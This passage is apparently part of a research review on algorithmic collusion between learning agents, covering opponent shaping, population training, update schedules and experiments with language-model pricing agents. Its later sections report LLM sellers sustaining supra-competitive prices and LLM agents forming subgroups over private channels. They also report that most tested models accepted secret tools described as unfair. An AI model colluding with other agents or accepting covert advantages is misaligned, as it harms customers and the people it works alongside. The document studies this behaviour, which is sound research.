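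Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents remembered the last round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. An agent that defected alone got 0 and its partner −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. These correspond to 0.02 and 0.94 on the collusion index. The researchers found tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time among LOLA agents and 21 percent among naive ones.

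These agents could calculate their payoffs exactly and knew each other's strategies. When they had to estimate the gradients from experience, LOLA agents still earned −1.17. They were also tested in a more complicated game, in which two agents collect coloured coins and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. About 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but the share fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer each other's strategies from behaviour.

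In a further experiment, Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of learner:

| Learner | Payoff against a naive learner | Payoff against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A LOLA agent earned more than its naive partner, but the naive agent also did better than it would have against another naive learner. LOLA earned more than naive learning whatever the partner used, so two self-interested owners would both adopt it and their agents would cooperate. In the den Boer experiments, by contrast, the choice was between Exp3 and Q-learning, and the algorithm that earned more individually led to less collusion. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, less than an ordinary LOLA agent would have.

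Cooperation seems to come from shaping rather than anticipation. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) tested agents that kept the anticipation term but dropped the shaping term, and these mostly defected. They also built a compromise that weakens the shaping term whenever it would keep agents from settling at an ordinary resting point, and these agents learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA agents did. Cooperation in this game therefore does not seem to require a new resting point. Shaping steers the agents to an existing one that naive learners rarely reach, whereas in the memoryless pricing market it creates a new one.

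Shaping can also leave both agents worse off. Letcher and colleagues imagine a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. Each rider's loss is $(x+y)^2$ minus twice their own force, because they have to coordinate but find it easier to pedal forwards. Naive learners settle where the forces add up to 1. Each LOLA agent pedals harder because it expects the other to give way. With equal starting forces, a step size of 0.1 and all three terms of the formula, LOLA agents' forces add up to 1.33, and each rider's loss is 0.44, compared with 0 for naive learners.

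*COLA* (2022) attributes this behaviour to an inconsistency in LOLA: each agent assumes that the other is a naive learner, even when both use LOLA. Its proposed method, consistent learning with opponent-learning awareness (COLA), tries to remove this inconsistency.

### Shaping without access to the other agent

LOLA would be hard to use in a market because a firm does not normally know its rival's parameters or learning rule. Later methods need less information. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies opponent shaping to language models, distinguishes two kinds of methods. Some build the opponent's update into the learning rule, while others learn to influence the opponent by observing how it reacts over many games.

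Advantage Alignment, a method from 2025, avoids calculating the opponent's update. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that the agent weights how good an action is for the others by how well its own recent actions turned out for itself. The agent therefore favours actions that benefit the others when it has been doing well and actions that harm them when it has been doing badly. This builds reciprocity into the learning rule, and the method works with more than two agents.

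*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) also generalises LOLA. The agent differentiates through the rule that updates its opponent's internal state, which may be the opponent's parameters, as in LOLA, or its beliefs. In principle, a seller could shape its rival's beliefs about it even if the rival's program has stopped learning.

In the most recent method, a neural network replaces the hand-written learning rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network called DUOS to set how an agent changes its strategy after each match. Once deployed, DUOS receives only its own payoffs and the actions both sides took. They trained it against a mix of opponents that included naive learners and copies of itself, and rewarded it for its payoff over a whole series of matches.

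DUOS played a naive learner in a prisoner's dilemma that paid 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 percent. At these rates, DUOS earns about 4.4 per round and the naive learner only about 0.6, less than the 1 it could guarantee by always defecting. The collusion index is about 0.75, although the naive learner is worse off than under competition.

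This exploitation depends on timing. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS frozen at its final strategy, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The learner had cooperated earlier because DUOS kept changing while it was learning. Lee and colleagues did not compare training schedules, but alternating training with long turns would remove this means of exploitation, since each agent would learn against a fixed strategy. Alternating single steps might not, because DUOS would still change its strategy after every match.

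When DUOS played a copy of itself, both agents cooperated in 99.8 percent of the final rounds. This is weaker evidence of spontaneous collusion than it appears, because during training against copies the researchers credited each agent with the average of the two payoffs, which directly rewards cooperation.

### Leaders and followers

Unequal learning speeds do not move the resting points of gradient learning, so one agent learning faster than the other need not lead to exploitation. Two naive sellers in the Hansen market both end up at 0.40 even if their step sizes are very different, provided neither takes steps so large that it overshoots.

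Speed matters when the slower agent takes the faster one's response into account. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses learners whose step sizes shrink at different rates. The faster agent has practically finished adapting each time the slower one moves, so the slower one can act as a leader. To do so, it has to follow the total slope of its payoff:

$$\frac{dV_1}{dx} = \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}$$

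Here *y*\* is the follower's best response to *x*. In the Hansen market at the Nash price, the direct slope is 0, each unit increase in the rival's price adds 0.24 to the leader's profit, and the rival raises its price by a third of any increase in the leader's. The total slope is 0 + 0.24 × 1/3 = 0.08, so the leader raises its price, stopping at 0.457. A seller could measure this slope without knowing anything about its rival, by holding each price until the rival has adapted. A firm that deploys its program first and leaves it running is in a similar position.

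The leader does not necessarily exploit the follower, since in this market the follower gains more than the leader from the higher prices, as the profits in the earlier table show. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) points out that a follower in a prisoner's dilemma can secure the payoff from mutual defection whatever the leader does. In some other repeated games, however, an optimal leader can make the follower arbitrarily worse off than it would be in a single round.

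### Exploitation between identical learners

One agent can also end up exploiting the other even when neither has an advantage. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) studies two identical learners that remember only what the other did in the last round. Each learner cooperates with one probability if the other just cooperated and with another if the other just defected. Both learners update these probabilities simultaneously, gradually moving towards higher payoffs while treating the other's strategy as fixed.

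With the same payoffs as in the DUOS experiment, the learners could end up cooperating, defecting, or cooperating at unequal rates. Fujimoto and Kaneko's equations allow the following resting point, for example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 87% | 56% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 42% | 15% |
| Cooperates overall | 60% | 40% |
| Average payoff | 1.76 | 2.76 |

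Agent A earns 1 less than agent B but cannot improve its position by changing its strategy. If it cooperated less, B would too, which would cancel out the gain. A is still better off than under mutual defection, unlike the naive learner that faced DUOS. This outcome is both collusive and exploitative, with a collusion index of 0.63.

Which agent ends up exploited depends on the starting strategies, and small differences can change the outcome completely. The payoffs matter too. In the simulations, unequal outcomes arose only if

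$$T - R \;>\; P - S$$

which means that an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. In the two-price market both gains are exactly 1, so this form of exploitation should not occur there. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gains are 2 and 1. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the payoff from mutual cooperation to 4.5, only full cooperation and full defection remained.

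### Choosing how much to explore

An agent can also gain a speed advantage by exploring more, because it discovers profitable price cuts sooner. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) studies two memoryless Q-learners whose owners choose the exploration rates. Each owner sets a rate once, before learning starts, to maximize long-run average profit. Both Q-learners then update in every round.

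An exploration rate of zero is a safe choice. Suppose that in the two-price market, one program never explores and the other picks a random price 10 percent of the time. Both eventually learn to prefer the low price, but the exploring program still prices high in 5 percent of rounds. It earns an average of 0.95, while the program that never explores earns 1.15. If neither explores, the result depends on their starting values. They sometimes lock into high prices, and their long-run average payoff is never below the competitive payoff.

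An owner who chooses zero can therefore expect more than the competitive payoff, whatever the other owner does. Conjeaud concludes that in every equilibrium where neither owner randomises their choice, both earn more than under competition. Any excess counts as collusion in the theorem, however small, so the simulations give a better idea of how much prices rise.

Conjeaud simulated 1,600 combinations of exploration rates in a market like Calvano's and found two equilibria. In one, neither program explores. In the other, both explore more than would maximise their joint profit. An owner's best reply to most combinations leads towards this second equilibrium.

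Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma show why the owners choose so much exploration. When coupled sellers are both pricing high, the one that explores more is the first to learn that undercutting pays, and it profits until its rival learns the same. A higher exploration rate makes these one-sided periods longer and more frequent, but it shortens the periods when both price high. If the rate is too high, coupling never begins and there is nothing to exploit. The owners therefore choose a rate below the one that would end collusion.

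This restraint weakens as the number of sellers grows, because each seller's exploration has less effect on how much the others cooperate. With more sellers, average payoffs fell much faster when the owners chose their own rates than when Conjeaud kept the rates fixed.

The model assumes that owners know what they would earn at every combination of exploration rates. Real firms would have to learn this by experimenting in the market, and simulating each combination took two million rounds of pricing.

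## Whether training in a population prevents collusion

Almost every learner described so far faced a single opponent throughout its training. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) adapt measures used against human cartels. To prevent collusion, they suggest that platforms shuffle AI agents between groups, bring in new agents, hide or rotate identities, and mix models from different developers. Two agents can keep colluding only while each behaves as the other expects, so partners who never learned their arrangement should disrupt it.

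But an agent that has to do well with many partners may learn to test whether a partner will reciprocate a high price, and then cooperate with any that does, including rivals it has never met.

### Training against remembered opponents

In alternating best response, each learner trains only against its rival's latest strategy. Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, also takes the earlier ones into account. In its modern form, the learner plays each game against a randomly chosen past strategy of its rival and looks for the reply that earns the most on average against all of them.

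This can change the outcome of training. In alternating best response, tit-for-tat gave way to permanent low prices once seller A faced only the undercutter that seller B had become. Under fictitious play, half of A's games on that turn are against B's original tit-for-tat and half are against the undercutter. At a discount factor of 0.95, always pricing low earns A 23 against tit-for-tat and 20 against the undercutter, an average of 21.5. If A opens with the high price and switches to the low one only after B undercuts it, A earns 60 against tit-for-tat and 19 against the undercutter, an average of 39.5. Opening high therefore loses A only 1 against the undercutter and gains it 37 against tit-for-tat.

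Suppose A settles on Grim, which fits that description. B now faces an even mixture of Grim and A's earlier strategy of always pricing high. Always pricing low would earn B 23 against Grim and 80 against the earlier strategy, an average of 51.5. Pricing high earns 60 against both, so B goes back to the high price. Training against a remembered cooperative opponent has stopped the unravelling, at least for these turns.

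However, remembering past opponents does not lead sellers to cooperate if both start by always pricing low. They have only low-pricing opponents to remember, so they keep competing, as they do in alternating best response. Memoryless sellers also end up competing, whatever the mixture of opponents.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general procedure called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

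1. Each player starts with one stored strategy, which acts at random.
2. The program plays the stored strategies against each other and records the average payoffs in a table.
3. A rule turns this table into a weight for each stored strategy.
4. Each player trains a new strategy against the rival's stored ones, meeting each as often as its weight dictates. The program stores the result and returns to step 2.

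Lanctot and colleagues show that several familiar procedures differ only in the weights. Suppose the rival has three stored strategies and is currently learning a fourth:

| Procedure | Weights on the stored strategies, oldest first | Weight on the strategy still being learned |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous training | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Alternating best response | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
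| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium of the game between stored strategies | 0 |

In a pricing game, the choice of weights can decide whether training leads to collusion. Suppose both sellers have stored Grim and the strategy of always pricing low. A seller's discounted profits are:

| | Rival uses Grim | Rival always prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Grim** | 60 | 19 |
| **Seller always prices low** | 23 | 20 |

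In this table, it is an equilibrium for both players to use Grim, and also for both to always price low. The double oracle method could therefore keep training against either strategy, depending on which equilibrium its solver finds. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in games that are not zero-sum, best replies to one equilibrium can be too specialised, so they make the learner meet every stored strategy at least occasionally. In this market that precaution would favour collusion, because Grim earns more than always pricing low when more than 1 in 38 opponents use Grim.

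PSRO is slow because each new strategy may have to relearn the basics of the game. A league runs the process continuously, with current agents learning against each other and against frozen copies of past versions. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, in a league. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version of PSRO is similar. Agents at a fixed number of levels all learn at once, each against periodically saved copies of agents at its own level and below. This makes simultaneous and alternating training harder to distinguish, since the saved copies are fixed but may be only slightly out of date.

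### Conventions that strangers cannot follow

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. They trained pairs several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. In a game of laser tag where agents see only part of the map, swapping partners cut the combined reward by 34 percent on the smallest map and 72 percent on the hardest. When agents instead trained against mixtures of stored strategies, the losses were 5.5 and 15 percent. On the hardest map, this training lowered the reward with original partners from 20.2 to 18.7 but raised the reward with swapped partners from 5.7 to 15.9. Swapping made almost no difference in two other games, probably because they required little coordination.

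*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show where this dependence comes from. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent learns to pull one of the 1-point levers and always matches its own copy. An agent from another run has probably settled on a different lever, so the two match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

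Their alternative, other-play, randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game, separately for each partner. The nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so an agent can no longer rely on its partner choosing the same one. The 0.9 lever is unique, so relabeling does not affect it. Agents trained this way choose it and score 0.9 with each other, even if they were trained separately.

The same problem arises in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange limited hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The extra task in the table was to predict whether a card was playable.

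| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents invented private codes. One agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play relabelled the colours, which made such codes harder to form. People also scored higher with an other-play agent, with 20 board-game players averaging 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

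Population training alone did not remove the codes. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents. Agents scored about 23.5 with partners from their own population and 20 with partners from the other. The two populations used colour hints quite differently, and did well together only because they seldom gave them. Hu and colleagues also trained a series of agents, each against all its predecessors, much as in fictitious play. The fifth agent scored 7.2 with itself and 2.0 with its counterparts from other runs.

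A population can turn a private convention into one that all its members share. Failing to coordinate hurts only the players in Hanabi, but in a market it would protect customers. Whether population training weakens that protection depends partly on whether rival firms' programs were trained together, as they would be if a supplier trained its pricing programs in one population and sold them to competing firms.

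### Pricing agents that meet a new rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues tested whether collusive pricing also depends on sellers keeping the partners they trained with. They trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in a market like Calvano's, where each seller chose from 20 prices and remembered the last round. They ran 250 sessions at each of eight cost levels between 1 and 1.7, and the average collusion index ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. They then froze the sellers' strategies and matched sellers from different sessions.

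When the new rival had the same costs, play fell to the Nash level on average. Giving the frozen sellers more time did not help. When the rival's costs differed, the index fell by 72 percent on average, and the higher values that remained came mainly from the lower-cost seller's profits.

Sellers trained in separate sessions could fail to collude with each other even if they had settled on the same high price, because they had learned different responses to every other price. Eschenbaum and colleagues traced two examples in full. In each, the new pair could settle into any of several outcomes, none of which was the high price both sellers had charged before. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* confirms the pattern in 2,000 rematches among sellers from 1,024 frozen pairs. Its index, calculated from prices instead of profits, fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and to 0.138 when the sellers came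 from pairs that had charged the same price.

The same audit matched the sellers with a Grim opponent that was ready to keep prices high. Within four rounds, 77 percent undercut it and triggered its permanent punishment. Training with one partner had not taught them to recognise another that would cooperate.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found two ways to restore collusion. One was to let the sellers keep learning without random exploration. Each seller eventually regained 65 to 88 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, but this took so long that the researchers doubted it would be practical in a real market.

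The other approach was to let sellers see only their own last price during training. These sellers charged high prices mainly in the higher-cost markets, and their collusion index hardly changed when they met new rivals. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that firms might make collusion robust by coordinating on how they design their programs. But the result is partly automatic, because a frozen seller that cannot see its rival's prices follows the same price path against anyone. It also cannot punish a price cut. Courthoud's retraining test showed that a rival can learn to exploit such a seller, so a firm would have good reason to abandon the design.

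Recovery through further learning may also be faster than Eschenbaum and colleagues feared. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting strategies by how well they colluded and how well they resisted exploitation. They then modelled the owners' choice of strategy type and learning rate as a game, excluding pairs that had trained together. When both sellers had a cost of 1, the collusion index after 10,000 rounds was about 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the equilibrium. At one price change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds would take just over three months.

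Collusion was weaker when both sellers' costs were 0.8, because undercutting was more attractive. It did not last when one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the lower-cost seller did better by competing. The Calvano sellers still colluded at unequal costs, but they had trained together and their owners could not choose a strategy. The findings of Luo and colleagues give more support to the recommendation to mix different kinds of agents than to the one to rotate similar agents.

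The agents that had not trained together in these experiments were still quite alike because they came from the same training procedures. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this concern in cooperative games by testing whether coordination methods are robust to differences in implementation. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger mismatch between agents prevented collusion. Two patient language-model sellers reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, but a language model paired with a trained Q-learner never did, because the Q-learner did not respond to the language model's attempts to cooperate.

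Each of these pricing agents trained with only one partner before facing an unfamiliar one. The experiments show how fragile the resulting arrangements are, but not what an agent would learn by training with many rivals.

### Cooperation learned from a mixed pool

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question, though it uses the prisoner's dilemma instead of a market. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner gets −1. The agents are sequence models, neural networks that take in the whole history of a 100-round game. They can adapt to an opponent "in-context", meaning during a game and without any change to the network.

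Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy that responded only to the last round, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The learner had to work out from the play which kind of opponent it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried.

Weis and colleagues then removed one feature of the training at a time. Learners ended up defecting when they trained only with each other, and also when they met the full mixture but received information identifying their opponent at the start of each game. Cooperation here therefore required both variety and anonymity, which Idowu and colleagues recommend as protections against collusion. The first comparison is imperfect because, for one of the two algorithms, the researchers also changed the initial training data when they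 removed the fixed strategies.

To find out why variety had this effect, the researchers rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the other side just enough to make cooperation worthwhile while keeping the larger share.

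In the two-price market, suppose an extorting seller always prices low after its rival prices low, but prices high 60 percent of the time after its rival prices high. Each high price costs the rival 1 now and gives it a 60 percent chance of earning 3 more in the next round. A patient rival will therefore always price high. It earns an average of 1.8 per round, more than the 1 it would get if both priced low, while the extorter averages 3.4.

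In the last stage, Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other. Each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more within games, and training then reinforced this change until both cooperated. This resembles opponent shaping, but neither agent needs a formula for the other's learning, because an agent that adapts during a game can be shaped. The result was less stable with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some A2C pairs moved towards cooperation but later returned to defection.

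Weis and colleagues present the result as progress in getting self-interested agents to cooperate. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma harms nobody outside the game. But if the two actions were a high and a low price, the same behaviour would be collusion in the broad sense, at the customers' expense.

It is less certain to meet Harrington's narrower definition. Partway through training, the learners mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate, so their cooperation was at least partly conditional. But Weis and colleagues did not force one of two cooperating learners to defect and then measure the other's response. The cooperating learners had also trained with each other, which leaves open whether they would cooperate with learners from a separate pool.

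This is still the best evidence that population training can cause collusion instead of preventing it. It may apply less to markets, because the random strategies in the pool gave the learners a reason to study their opponents, and competitors' pricing programs might not be so varied.

### When a whole population updates at once

Even with many partners, the update schedule can matter. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. The players had no memory and always either cooperated or defected. In each generation, every player played its neighbours and itself, then copied the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in shifting patterns.

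All the players in that simulation changed strategy at the same time. *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (Huberman and Glance, 1993) repeated it with players that updated one at a time, in random order. The simulation started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updates, cooperation was still widespread after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, all of them were defecting within about a hundred generations.

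The first few moves suggest why. Suppose a player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.9 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The lone defector scores 15.2 from its eight neighbours, and no cooperator can score more than 9. If all eight neighbours copy it at once, the defectors mostly face each other, and none scores more than 9.5. If only one copies it, that neighbour still has seven cooperators around it and scores 13.3, so defection is more likely to spread again before the defectors greatly reduce each other's scores.

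This result supports the view that simultaneous updating encourages cooperation among memoryless agents, although through a different mechanism from coupling. These players copy successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, so the result may not apply to Q-learners.

Huberman and Glance argued that simultaneous updating was unrealistic because social systems rarely have a common clock. Nowak and May replied that cooperators and defectors also coexist in continuous time over a wide range of settings, including when players are placed at random and the highest scorer does not always win. If so, separate updates would eliminate cooperation only in particular settings.

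Grilo and Correia, in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, argue that models of biological and social systems should also include levels of synchrony between fully simultaneous and fully separate updates. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, examined such intermediate cases and found evidence of an abrupt transition, so a small change in timing can sometimes have a large effect. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* uses simultaneous updates to model populations whose generations replace each other all at once, and separate updates to model populations whose generations overlap.

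Firms that retrain their pricing programs on their own schedules are closer to the second case, but they often work from old data. Huberman and Glance simulated this too, letting players update separately using out-of-date scores. More cooperation survived as the delay grew.

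## What experiments with language models show

Most of the agents described so far learned to set prices only by playing against a rival. A large language model, which is trained on a large body of text and then on feedback on its answers, can set plausible prices from the first round. If two such models keep prices high without having trained together, the order in which they learned cannot be the cause. Other language models do train together, and the schedule could matter for them.

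### Pricing without joint training

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents with fixed weights in the standard market, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its unit cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous round, because the model keeps no memory between rounds. Its input did not include the demand function or the fact that its rival was a program.

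Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second invited risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the Nash level with both prompts. With the first, prices were sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that a lower price sells more, so they were not missing that information.

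In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer model GPT-5.2, using only the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit corresponds to a collusion index of only 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every round would have an index of 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between sellers, rounds or runs.

The wording also affects prices in another model, though prices there are lower. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the Nash price in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt and 29 percent with the second, and the average price with the second was below Nash. So two competing language models do not always set high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose quantities of several products divided the market, much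 as Banchio and Mantegazza's advertisers divided search keywords.

### Whether the models punish price cuts

Fish and colleagues looked in the price histories for signs that agents punished a rival's price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own in the next round by about 1 cent with the first prompt and about 0.2 cents with the second. Price changes faded gradually, so with the first prompt a rival's permanent 10-cent cut would eventually lower the agent's price by about 2 cents.

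A reaction of that size is a weak deterrent. In this market, a patient seller facing it would want to undercut any common price above about 1.56, and these agents charged much more. The average reaction may understate how they would react to a large, deliberate cut, but the measured reactions alone do not make the high prices a best response.

The agents' notes provide better evidence that fear of retaliation plays a part. Fish and colleagues went back to an early round of each run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked for a new price. The new price was 0.039 higher on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both effects are small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

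Another test gives evidence against punishment as the explanation. If the threat of future losses keeps prices high, prices should fall when the agents care less about the future, as they did among Calvano's Q-learners. Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but the average price stayed at 1.69. However, the prompt gave no discount rate, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before, so the instruction may have drawn their attention to the future.

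These agents had not trained against each other, but both sellers in a run were copies of the same model, as when competing firms buy the same pricing software. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more than the other. A firm that knew this would have a reason to switch to that prompt.

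### What the agents see and how often they decide

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model as a seller. In the first, the model sets a price every round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices. In the second, only once every 25 or 50 rounds, the model reads a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices, and assigns a probability to each price on a grid. The program then draws prices at random according to those probabilities until the model's next decision.

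The products were identical, so all consumers bought from the cheaper seller. Consumers received 15 percent of the available surplus (the gains from trade that buyers and sellers split) with pairs of the first kind and 95 percent with pairs of the second.

Bichler and colleagues started with the first design in the standard market and changed its features to find out which difference mattered. In the table, 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

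| Change to the first design | Price level |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 |
| Choose from a grid, or assign probabilities to prices | about 1 |
| Hide the rival's price | roughly half the original level |
| Summarise the history | roughly half the original level |
| Hide the rival's price and summarise the history | lower again |
| All of these, with a decision every 50 rounds | 0.13 |

This supports the view that what agents observe matters more than when they learn. The last row comes closest to varying an update schedule, because each agent keeps its pricing policy fixed for 50 rounds. But those agents also choose prices differently from the agents in the row above, so the longer interval may have contributed little. Each row averages five runs, and single runs varied widely when the researchers changed the information.

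Hiding prices does not always restore competition. In one run, an agent of the first kind faced one that assigned probabilities every round. When both saw the other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356, just below the ceiling of 0.36. When the second agent could not see the first's prices, the average was 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level of about 0.12. Despite having less information, the second agent took 71 percent of the profit, because the first kept returning to a high price that the second could undercut.

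High prices and exploitation can also occur together. Two agents running GPT-5.6 Terra, another 2026 model, differed only in how they saw the price history. They charged the ceiling price in almost every round and split the profit equally. When Bichler and colleagues let the model reason before answering, the price fell only to 0.34, but one agent took 96 percent of the profit. These are single runs, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

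Language models can also exploit agents that are still learning. Over 2,000 rounds, the version that decided every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit against each of four learning algorithms, including Exp3 and UCB. It undercut them while they were still exploring. The version that set a price every round did worse against a learner that could calculate what every price would have earned. That learner stayed one or two steps below the language model's price and took 71 percent of the profit.

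### Collusion inside teams

Language models can also collude within a team with a common goal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define collusion as a subgroup coordinating in a way that harms the whole team's objective. Their agents discuss and then carry out tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. Because each task has an exact scoring rule, the researchers can calculate how much more an agent would have earned by changing only its own action. They say a subgroup has an advantage if its members come closer to their best possible rewards than the other agents do.

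Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it against the other agents. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the models. This is weak evidence on its own, since random variation would produce a rise in about half the models even if the channel had no effect. A separate language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its rating rose by at least one point in only two models.

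When the researchers told the pair to maximise its combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 models and the rating rose by at least one point in 15. But the models whose messages looked more collusive did not gain more. The correlation between the two measures was −0.14, practically zero for a sample of 19. Nakamura and colleagues describe cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in their messages to collude but often do not act on the plan.

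An agent may lack the means to carry out such a plan. In the hospital task, subgroups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than subgroups of department agents, which had fewer useful actions. Messages alone are therefore a poor measure of collusion, and actions alone are also a poor measure when a plan fails for practical reasons. The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more opportunity to communicate.

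In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would accept the means to collude. The agents played a bluffing card game or harvested apples from a shared orchard. One agent was offered a private channel or private strategic hints, described as secret and unfair to the other players. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who also had to agree.

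Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98 percent of the time, even though the offers described them as unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, however, Qwen accepted the channel in 58 percent of offers and the hints in 90 percent, while Claude accepted the channel in 100 percent and the hints in 49 percent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A model that refuses a tool labelled unfair may therefore accept the same tool under another description.

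The goal in the prompt affected some models' decisions. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints in 14 percent of offers, down from 100 percent, although it still always accepted the private channel. Removing the instruction did not change the decisions of the eight models with publicly available weights.

Zeng and Rudzicz also let four small models play with the tools, because accepting a tool is not in itself collusion. Allied agents coordinated against the others and built up a lasting lead in points. This result follows partly from the hints, which in the card game included an instruction not to challenge a partner's bluffs.

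None of these experiments included joint training, so no update schedule can explain their results. Collusion can come from what the models already know, what their prompts emphasise and what they observe during the game. A schedule could still strengthen or weaken an existing tendency. An experiment on joint training would therefore have to measure how much the models' behaviour changes during training. Otherwise, researchers might mistake the models' existing behaviour for an effect of the schedule.

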